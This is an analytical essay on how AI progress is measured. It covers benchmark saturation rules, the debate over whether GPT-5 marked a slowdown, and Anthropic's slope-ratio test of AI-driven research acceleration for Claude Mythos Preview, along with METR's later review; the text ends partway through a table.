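Broad surveys avoid relying on a dozen famous examples, but they mostly don't measure the time to reach human level. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 records of best scores over time by their shape. About 43% showed steady growth, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed flat before a late burst. To compare different tests, they scaled each record from its first result to its last, so a benchmark whose best score went from 40% to 60% and then 62% would look nearly finished after its second result, even if people score 95%. They note that a record can level off because scores have reached the test's maximum, the technology has stalled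 or people have lost interest.

The most thorough recent survey, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 text benchmarks at a single point in time. Most came from developers' reports and highly cited papers. The survey defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and too similarly to tell apart. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

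These shares don't show how long any benchmark took to saturate. Older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated even at a constant pace, because developers have had longer to beat them. The overall share can also rise because people launch fewer new benchmarks. If they launched none, the share would eventually reach 100% without any change in how long a benchmark lasts.

Akhtar and colleagues found that young benchmarks were almost as saturated as old ones despite having had much less time, but this may reflect how the sample was selected rather than acceleration. They required recent leaderboard data, and benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. An old test that models saturated long ago is less likely to meet these conditions than one that is still informative, so the sample probably understates saturation among old benchmarks.

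### How the definition changes the count

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error in that gap:

index = e^(−(gap/error)²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The error depends on the number of questions, n, but the researchers calculate it as if each test had only √n questions, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate.

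That adjustment can change whether a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. Treating it as a test of 20 questions gives an index of 0.86, which counts as saturated, while using all 400 gives 0.05, which does not. Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions on their 60 benchmarks. The two rankings from least to most saturated were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when sorted into five levels of saturation. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48% in the same band.

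The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. If the top models on the 400-question benchmark scored 30% and 26%, the index would rise to 0.92, even though most of the test would remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues define this as stagnation rather than saturation, but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice.

Other researchers use simpler rules. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. Krakauer sets the threshold at 90% and also proposes testing whether the spread of scores among models of the same period has shrunk to almost nothing. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices based on 64 benchmarks, looks at the share of frontier models that score within a chosen margin of a benchmark's ceiling.

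| Rule | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Any model reaches 80% (*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*) | Nearly all from before 2025 |
| Top five models hard to tell apart (Akhtar and colleagues) | 29 of 60 |
| Frontier models within 0.10 of the ceiling (Zhu) | 6 |
| Frontier models within 0.05 of the ceiling (Zhu) | 3 |
| Frontier models within 0.02 of the ceiling (Zhu) | 1 |

The studies use different samples, but Zhu's three counts come from the same data, so the increase from one to six is due only to the change in margin.

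Two rules for saturation can also give different results for the same benchmark. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan on which 108 models scored between 0% and 91.6% in October 2026, with a median of 45.4%. The test is saturated by Krakauer's 90% threshold but far from saturated judging by the spread of scores. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) therefore uses separate ratings for how well a benchmark distinguishes models and how much room it leaves for higher scores. BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, gets 0.80 on the first rating but only 0.33 on the second.

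### Tests aimed just above current models

Part of the original claim holds despite these objections. If benchmarks still took between one and eight years to beat, only one in eight of those from 2024 would have been beaten by 2025. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that models had reached 80% on nearly every benchmark from before 2025. Leaving out slow cases can't explain that result, because there were hardly any unbeaten benchmarks to leave out. However, 80% may be below human level, and the study could use only benchmarks with reported scores. The result still makes a return to benchmarks that last for decades look very unlikely, so the shift that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021 was probably real.

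There is much less evidence that lifetimes have kept shrinking since then. GLUE lasted about a year. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions from late 2023, lasted about two, according to Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI. In their 2023 update, the chart's makers found slightly less steep curves for newer language benchmarks than for GLUE and SuperGLUE, which they attributed to harder tests and a switch to giving models few or no worked examples. The 2026 AI Index warns in its highlights that models saturate tests "in months", but later states that harder tests often stay useful for a few years.

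Even a real decline in lifetimes would not have to mean faster progress. A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how far above current models its builders aim and on how sharply its scores rise with ability. Under the ECI formula, the time it takes the best models to go from 10% to 90% is

time = 2 × ln 9/(α × pace)

At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a benchmark's lifetime, the time the best score takes to rise from 10% to 90%, would be 3.9 years for WeirdML, which has a slope α of 0.08, and 1.5 years for ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21. Lewis found that slopes for benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as before, which would shorten lifetimes by a third even if the pace stayed the same. The starting score also matters, because the best score reaches 90% in half the time if it starts at 50% instead of 10%.

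Builders seem to make benchmarks easier, relative to the best models, than they used to. Burnham recalls that it was once almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero, and now advises builders to try sample tasks on current models before making a full test. OpenTWBench went further and used questions selected to be at the edge of what the models of August 2026 could answer. Stronger models kept arriving, so the questions stayed centred on that edge for only six weeks, though the test still separates models well. Such a short lifetime results from the design and is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

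How hard a benchmark was meant to be cannot explain every case, however. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI intended MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its builders also meant to be hard for AI, the best scores rose by 30 percentage points in a year.

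Progress itself may have narrowed the margin, because tasks well beyond the best models are increasingly expensive to write. Benchmarks could then become shorter-lived even if models improved at a constant rate, since new benchmarks would start closer to being solved. To distinguish this effect from faster progress, an analyst would have to include each benchmark's starting score and slope in the survival model, along with its launch year.

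## Whether GPT-5 showed a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI", meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Many commentators disagreed. In the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) found the model underwhelming and suggested that progress was slowing. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, judged it slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others.

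Others denied that progress had stalled. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributed the impression of a stall to expectations dating back to GPT-4, the first model in the series that many companies found useful enough to build into their products. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* accepted that GPT-5 was not a big improvement on GPT-4 but argued that this didn't mean AI progress had stopped.

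Both sides could cite benchmarks. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5 trailed Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives the scores as 65.7% against 66.7% on the first version and 9.9% against 16% on the second. In the post *GPT-5*, Wildeford noted that the model was about level with its rivals on GPQA's science questions and that its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend. On the other side, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported a record 96.7% on τ²-bench telecom, a two-month-old test of using software tools. OpenAI also reported records on two coding tests, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Aider polyglot.

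Some of the sceptics' evidence isn't relevant to the pace of the field. GPT-5's score below Grok 4's shows that OpenAI didn't lead on those puzzles, but Grok 4's higher score is also part of AI progress. GPT-5's gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend, which is evidence against a slowdown.

### Which model to compare it with

The size of GPT-5's advance depends mostly on the earlier model used for comparison. The table uses Ho and colleagues' ability estimates from their longer data series and divides each gain by the time between the two releases.

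| Earlier model | Release | Estimated ability | Gain to GPT-5 (2.61) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.62 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.26 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.48 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 is more than seven times its gain over o3, but the yearly pace is almost the same. GPT-5 looked like a small step from o3 because it came out less than four months later. At a steady 0.42 units a year, models released four months apart differ by 0.14 units, and models released 29 months apart differ by 1.0.

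Measuring from GPT-4.5 gives a pace almost three times as fast because GPT-4.5 was behind the frontier when it came out. It was a conventional model, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored higher two months earlier. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore includes the difference between the two kinds of model as well as five months of progress. Such comparisons can produce absurd results. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an estimated ability of 1.76, and o1 came out 27 days later with 2.26, a gain that implies a pace of almost 7 units a year.

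o3 is a better starting point than GPT-4.5 for measuring the pace of the frontier, but whether GPT-5 shows a slowdown still depends on which trend it is compared with. The gain of 0.42 units a year equals the average in Ho and colleagues' longer series. In their main analysis, which starts in 2023, the gain from o3 to GPT-5 is 0.14 units, or about 0.45 a year. That is below the analysis's average of 0.55 and a third below the faster pace they found after April 2024.

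This could be a real slowdown, but GPT-5 would have kept up the faster pace with a score only about 0.07 units higher, which is less than 2 ECI points. Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-5.5 has an interval about 5 points wide, so an error in either model's score could easily account for the shortfall. One pair of models four months apart isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed.

Anyone measuring GPT-5 also has to choose which model and level of reasoning effort to test. *AISN #61*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, describes GPT-5 as a system of two models, a fast one that resembles an improved GPT-4o and a reasoning model that resembles o3. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) tested GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. On the company's Intelligence Index, it scored 68 at the highest level, a new record, but only 44 at the lowest, close to the older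 GPT-4.1. The highest level used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest.

### The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-5

Many people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.99 units compared with 0.61).

Because the early data are sparse, it is uncertain which of these steps is larger. The two would be equal if GPT-3's true ability were 0.38 units (about 9 ECI points) lower, and Epoch AI's range for Megatron-Turing NLG, another early model, is 33 points wide. The comparison also uses text-davinci-001, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The original 2020 model would probably score lower, which would make the first step larger. The comparison also assumes that a unit of ability means the same at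 both ends of the scale, which benchmark scores can't establish.

Epoch AI compared each model with its predecessor on benchmarks that were prominent at the time, rather than on a common scale, and found dramatic improvements for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. This shows that GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 on prominent 2025 benchmarks, but not whether it improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on its own predecessor. A benchmark tends to become prominent when models have begun to improve on it and still have room to improve, so this method would find large gains for most generations of models.

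The many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 probably made GPT-5 feel like a smaller advance. Scores on the OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% to 87%, but o1 had already reached 73%, so someone who had followed each release saw only the last 14 points as new. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed 17 times after February 2024, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises by about 2 points in seven weeks, so most new leaders will look only slightly better than the last.

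### Time horizons around GPT-5

METR's time horizon rose by almost half in less than four months, from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That is a doubling time of about 200 days, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. Measured from Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5 and had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, the doubling time is about three months. But the length of task that models complete 80% of the time rose only from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5, and at that pace it would take almost a year to double.

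These doubling times differ so much because each depends on two noisy estimates. METR's January 2026 task revision shows how easily a slowdown between models can appear or disappear. The table gives the doubling times, in days, implied by METR's old and revised estimates for three models.

| Step | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 204 | 137 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 | 188 |

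On the old tasks, progress was slow up to GPT-5 and twice as fast afterwards. On the revised tasks, it was faster up to GPT-5 than afterwards. Both sets cover the same three models, so the change in tasks alone moved the apparent slowdown from before GPT-5 to after it. Over the whole period from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the two sets give much closer doubling times, 137 and 158 days.

METR did not see a stall at the time. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that AI's ability to do software tasks on its own might recently have improved faster than the long-term trend.

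### An index that changed its tests

The Artificial Analysis index gave sceptics some support. GPT-5's record score of 68 was probably only a point or so higher than o3's, since Artificial Analysis described the medium setting's score of 67 as close to o3. The company wrote that the increase was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 or from GPT-4o to o1.

The Artificial Analysis index changed twice in the three days before GPT-5's launch. According to its published version history, version 2.1 replaced two mathematics tests with a newer one and added a test of following instructions on 5 August. Version 2.2 added a test of reasoning over long documents the next day. GPT-5's score of 68 therefore came from a different set of tests than an o3 score saved in July. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis added τ²-bench telecom, on which OpenAI had reported 96.7% for GPT-5, and a set of hard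 tasks in a computer terminal.

Replacing tests can hide progress or make it look like decline. Suppose an index averages an easy test and a harder one, and the best model scores 90% and 50%, for an index of 70. A newer model then improves on both tests, scoring 95% and 65%, which would raise the index to 80. But if the analyst has replaced the easy test with a new one on which the newer model scores 45%, the index falls to 55. If the model scores 75% on the new test, the index stays at 70.

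Artificial Analysis made a much larger change in January 2026 with version 4.0. It removed three tests, including MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, and added three covering office work, factual knowledge and research-level physics. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the previous one. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed all eight tests it had used for GPT-5 at launch, except for a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

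| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | GPT-5 | 68 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| March 2026 | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

A line through these scores would show a sharp drop after GPT-5, a partial recovery and then seven flat months. The only rise measured with a single version of the tests is the 7 points between January and March 2026. The January scores are from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*, and the March scores are from Artificial Analysis' model comparison page *GPT-5 (high) vs. GPT-5 (high)*. The flat stretch from March to October comes from further changes to the tests. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's best score on the ECI rose from 157.7 to 169.

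Economists face the same problem when they change the goods in a price index, and they join the old and new versions at a date when both are available. Here one could add 23 points to every score on version 4.0, so that its 50 matches the old 73, or multiply every score by 73/50. The March score of 57 then becomes 80 or 83, a gain of 7 or 10 points since January. Joining removes the false drop, but the slope afterwards still depends on the method. Testing every model on the same version is safest, but this becomes harder as companies withdraw older models.

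### What later models showed

Later releases are much better evidence about the trend than GPT-5 alone. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months since GPT-5. METR still called the improvement on-trend, and the interval around its estimate ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the same month, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks.

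AI capabilities in general did not stall when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. On the ECI, progress continued at about the usual pace. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, 4 points above GPT-5 after a little over three months, or about 14 points a year. A single straight line also fits the records that reasoning models set from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas a lasting slowdown beginning with GPT-5 should have flattened the trend after August 2025. By November 2026 the record had reached 174, a gain of 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 20 points in the almost 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

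More evidence supports the narrower claim that making conventional models larger was bringing smaller returns. Epoch AI's trend line for conventional models rises by only 6 ECI points a year. But GPT-5 was a poor test of this claim. Ho and colleagues estimate that it used about a fifth as much computing power in training as Grok 4 and performed about as well, so its modest gain doesn't show what happens when a company trains a much larger model.

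### Complaints about the product

Much of the disappointment concerned things that the capability indices did not measure. According to Newport, more than 4,000 people signed a petition within days asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, and higher scores in mathematics or coding would not have answered their complaint. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus criticised launch charts whose bars didn't match their numbers and doubted that OpenAI had a lasting technical advantage over its competitors.

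The launch also had technical faults. TBPN Digest's *GPT-5 is facing a 'reverse DeepSeek moment'* (2025) argues that usage limits, missing features and a broken router gave a false impression that progress had stalled. This plausibly explains part of the reaction. The router is the software that decides which of GPT-5's models answers a question, and someone whose hard question went to the fast model would not have seen the performance behind the record score of 68.

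GPT-5 also improved in ways the August index did not count. *AISN #61* reports that GPT-5 made up facts markedly less often than earlier OpenAI models, both on public test questions and in real ChatGPT conversations. Artificial Analysis did not add a test that penalises made-up answers until January 2026. Even Marcus thought GPT-5's price was good, though he doubted that OpenAI would make a profit.

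The strongest practical objection was that benchmark gains might not make people more productive. In a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use the tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. When METR ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. The trial predates GPT-5 and there is no earlier result to compare it with, so it can't show whether usefulness was growing more slowly than before.

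## Anthropic's measure of acceleration for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic began using the slope of a capability trend to help judge whether a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerous. It measured the slope on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until then, mostly forecasters had been interested in whether capability trends change slope, but the question was now part of a company's safety policy.

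### Why a slope became a safety measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists automated AI research among the capabilities that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model could reach the threshold either by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

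Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from a later version of the policy. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On a scale where steady progress forms a straight line, doubling the pace makes the line twice as steep.

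Anthropic had previously relied on a set of research tasks because a model that failed them could hardly be accelerating research. Mythos Preview passed the mark for eight hours of skilled human work on every task, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out acceleration. On the task of making language model training faster, it achieved an average speed-up of 52 times, when 4 times would have been enough.

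Anthropic meant the slope to help show whether AI is speeding up progress, reasoning that AI cannot be doing so if progress as a whole has not sped up. That holds only if everything else stays the same. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 because computing power had become scarce, but AI assistance kept it at 14. The slope ratio would be 1, even though AI had doubled the pace. The later policy, version 3.2, compares progress with what Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", so this case would count as a doubling, and a straight trend line could not rule out such a doubling.

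### How Anthropic built the index

The AECI uses the same method as the ECI, with different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

To measure the trend, Anthropic kept only its own record-setting models and used each model's best score across thinking and effort settings. It then fitted two straight lines, one on each side of a breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

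As one of several checks, Anthropic re-estimated the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and drew error bars containing the middle 95% of the results. Because the subsamples are this large, the bars would need to be about twice as wide to account for a different choice of benchmarks. They also apply only to the individual scores, and Anthropic gives no such range for the slope ratio.

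Anthropic also checked the result by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. This is the right kind of test because related benchmarks are kept or removed together, but the card gives no numbers for it. The method section describes the outcome as "relative stability" of the slope ratio, while the conclusion reports that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method.

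In its walk-forward analysis, Anthropic refitted the whole index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This tested whether earlier models had also looked like a break in the trend when they were new. If every model had, and had later returned to the trend, Mythos Preview's jump would mean little. The card explains this check but does not report the results for the earlier models.

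Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could emphasise Mythos Preview's strengths or play them down. Anthropic used the mix it regularly tracks, which it acknowledges is also a selection. Companies probably track the skills they are trying hardest to improve, which would favour their newest models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends on the few that were hard enough.

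### A steep line through one model

The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. These are the two ends of the range:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Records after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 1 |

In the second row, Mythos Preview is the only record after the break. The second line starts where the first ends, so this one point determines its slope. The line fits the point perfectly whatever the score, and there is no scatter to show how reliable the slope is. For this reason, Epoch AI excluded the last tenth of the period from its search for a breakpoint.

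The slope of 67.4 points a year is also steeper than the direct rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Over the 61 days between the two models, it implies a gain of 11.3 points, but Anterola and colleagues, who read the scores off Anthropic's chart, put the models at about 152 and 161, or 9 points apart. The earlier line probably passes a couple of points below Opus 4.6, so the second line must also cover that distance. Measured directly between the two models, the pace is 54 points a year and the ratio is 3.4.

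The period is so short that small changes greatly affect the result. One extra AECI point for Mythos Preview adds 6 points a year to the second slope and 0.4 to the ratio. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been 2.9 instead of 4.3. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The break at Opus 4.5 is less sensitive to these changes, but its second line still covers only two records in a little over four months.

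There is good evidence that Mythos Preview scored above the old trend, but almost no evidence about how fast models would improve afterward. Anthropic accepted that the model scored above the trend and wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

### Four reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic could no longer use the slope to rule out acceleration by AI, because the line had bent. It still concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend.

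The first is that the gains came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would help competitors.

Anthropic's second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't measure what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, objects that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should be expected to cause a larger one. Greenblatt considers this a minor or moderate problem, but his objection seems right, and the timing argument offers reassurance only to someone who already accepts the first reason.

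The fourth reason is that when Anthropic followed up on early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

The third reason is the most disputed. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about 4 times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic replied that faster staff don't produce equally faster progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that the pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it through staff productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times.

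Greenblatt's estimate is about 5 times. He assumes that research output depends on labour and computing power in this way:

research speed = L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is how many times faster the staff work, and K is how many times larger the computing power for experiments becomes. If L is 4 and K stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt then assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times. For overall progress to go twice as fast, research must go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an L of 5.3.

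The exponent is a guess, and Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the effect of changing only the exponent.

| Exponent on labour | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 39 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just outside Greenblatt's range. That exponent isn't absurd, but Anthropic did not publish the model behind its figure. If the exponent were 0.7, staff who really worked 4 times as fast would already have doubled the pace of progress.

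Greenblatt doubts the value of 4 for L more than he doubts the exponent. Under his strict definition, an L of 4 means that AI is as useful as having every employee work without AI but do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. He guessed that L was about 1.55 at Anthropic, which by his formula speeds up progress by less than a fifth. The system card for Opus 4.7 later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic cautioned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions.

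Kwa (2026) made another estimate, based on code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.3, so even this result would leave Anthropic well short of the threshold.

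### Opus 4.7 and the models after it

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 1.0 point above the line through Anthropic's records up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. At the line's slope of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of schedule and Mythos Preview about five months. (In the Mythos Preview card, the slope up to Opus 4.6 had been 15.7. The change in the baseline alone would raise a ratio of 1.86 to 2.1.)

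Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. On that view, the jump was a one-off gain from the larger size, and progress within each size continued as before. The slope ratio did not reflect this evidence, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. The same was true of Opus 4.8 in May, which Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. A ratio based only on records can go months without a new data point, and weaker releases in the meantime cannot lower it.

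Anthropic kept the measure for later models, and its system card for Opus 5 has a section on the AECI trajectory. The company also came closer to saying that AI had doubled the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its task-based tests were saturating.

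*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

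### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

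Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is much better evidence than the April slope ratio because it covers a full year after the break and includes models that Anthropic had not released. After considering other evidence, METR estimated the acceleration at about 2 and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

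Across METR's alternative analyses, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end is well below the bottom of the 95% interval, so someone who looks only at the interval will miss how small the acceleration could be. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

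nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers a third. On this account, the 2024 speed-up in the ECI was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's trend showed no bend then, and bent by a similar factor in late 2025. The whole frontier did not speed up twice, so Anthropic's bend might be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. It would also help explain the 1.4, because an industry-wide baseline that starts in March 2024 already contains OpenAI's faster pace.

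The choice of models also affects Anthropic's measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the pace of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain. It raised the estimated ratio from roughly 1.7 in a recent Haiku system card to 1.9.

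A step can still account for part of the ratio. Suppose the true pace is 15 points a year, with a single 6-point jump halfway through the final year. If models arrive evenly and the earlier line is well established, a fitted line that bends at the start of that year will rise by about 22 points a year afterwards. The ratio is then 1.45, although the underlying pace never changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. This fit matched the data quite well, with a ratio of 1.63.

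| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Ratio |
|---|---|
| April 2026 system card, by breakpoint | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| METR, main AECI estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and change of slope | 1.63 |

All of these are above 1, and most are below 2. Anthropic's trend very probably steepened, but the AECI does not establish whether it reached the doubling named in the policy.

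How much of the change is due to AI also matters under the policy. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks non-AI factors influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which fits what Anthropic said in April, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and other factors explain a fifth of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. For AI to have doubled progress with the same 80% share, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before.

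Mowshowitz reports that METR's Cotra nevertheless reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed". The threshold's wording allows this reading because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and requires only that AI's substantial role be plausible. Outsiders can argue about the slope, but they can't check the 80% because much of the evidence for it is redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

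The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. AP (2026) made the broader report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work.

### A shared threshold for all companies

Anterola and colleagues had proposed in July 2026 that all the leading companies adopt one acceleration threshold, which outsiders could check. The three companies they studied word theirs differently:

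| Company | Acceleration that counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace expected without significant AI contributions |
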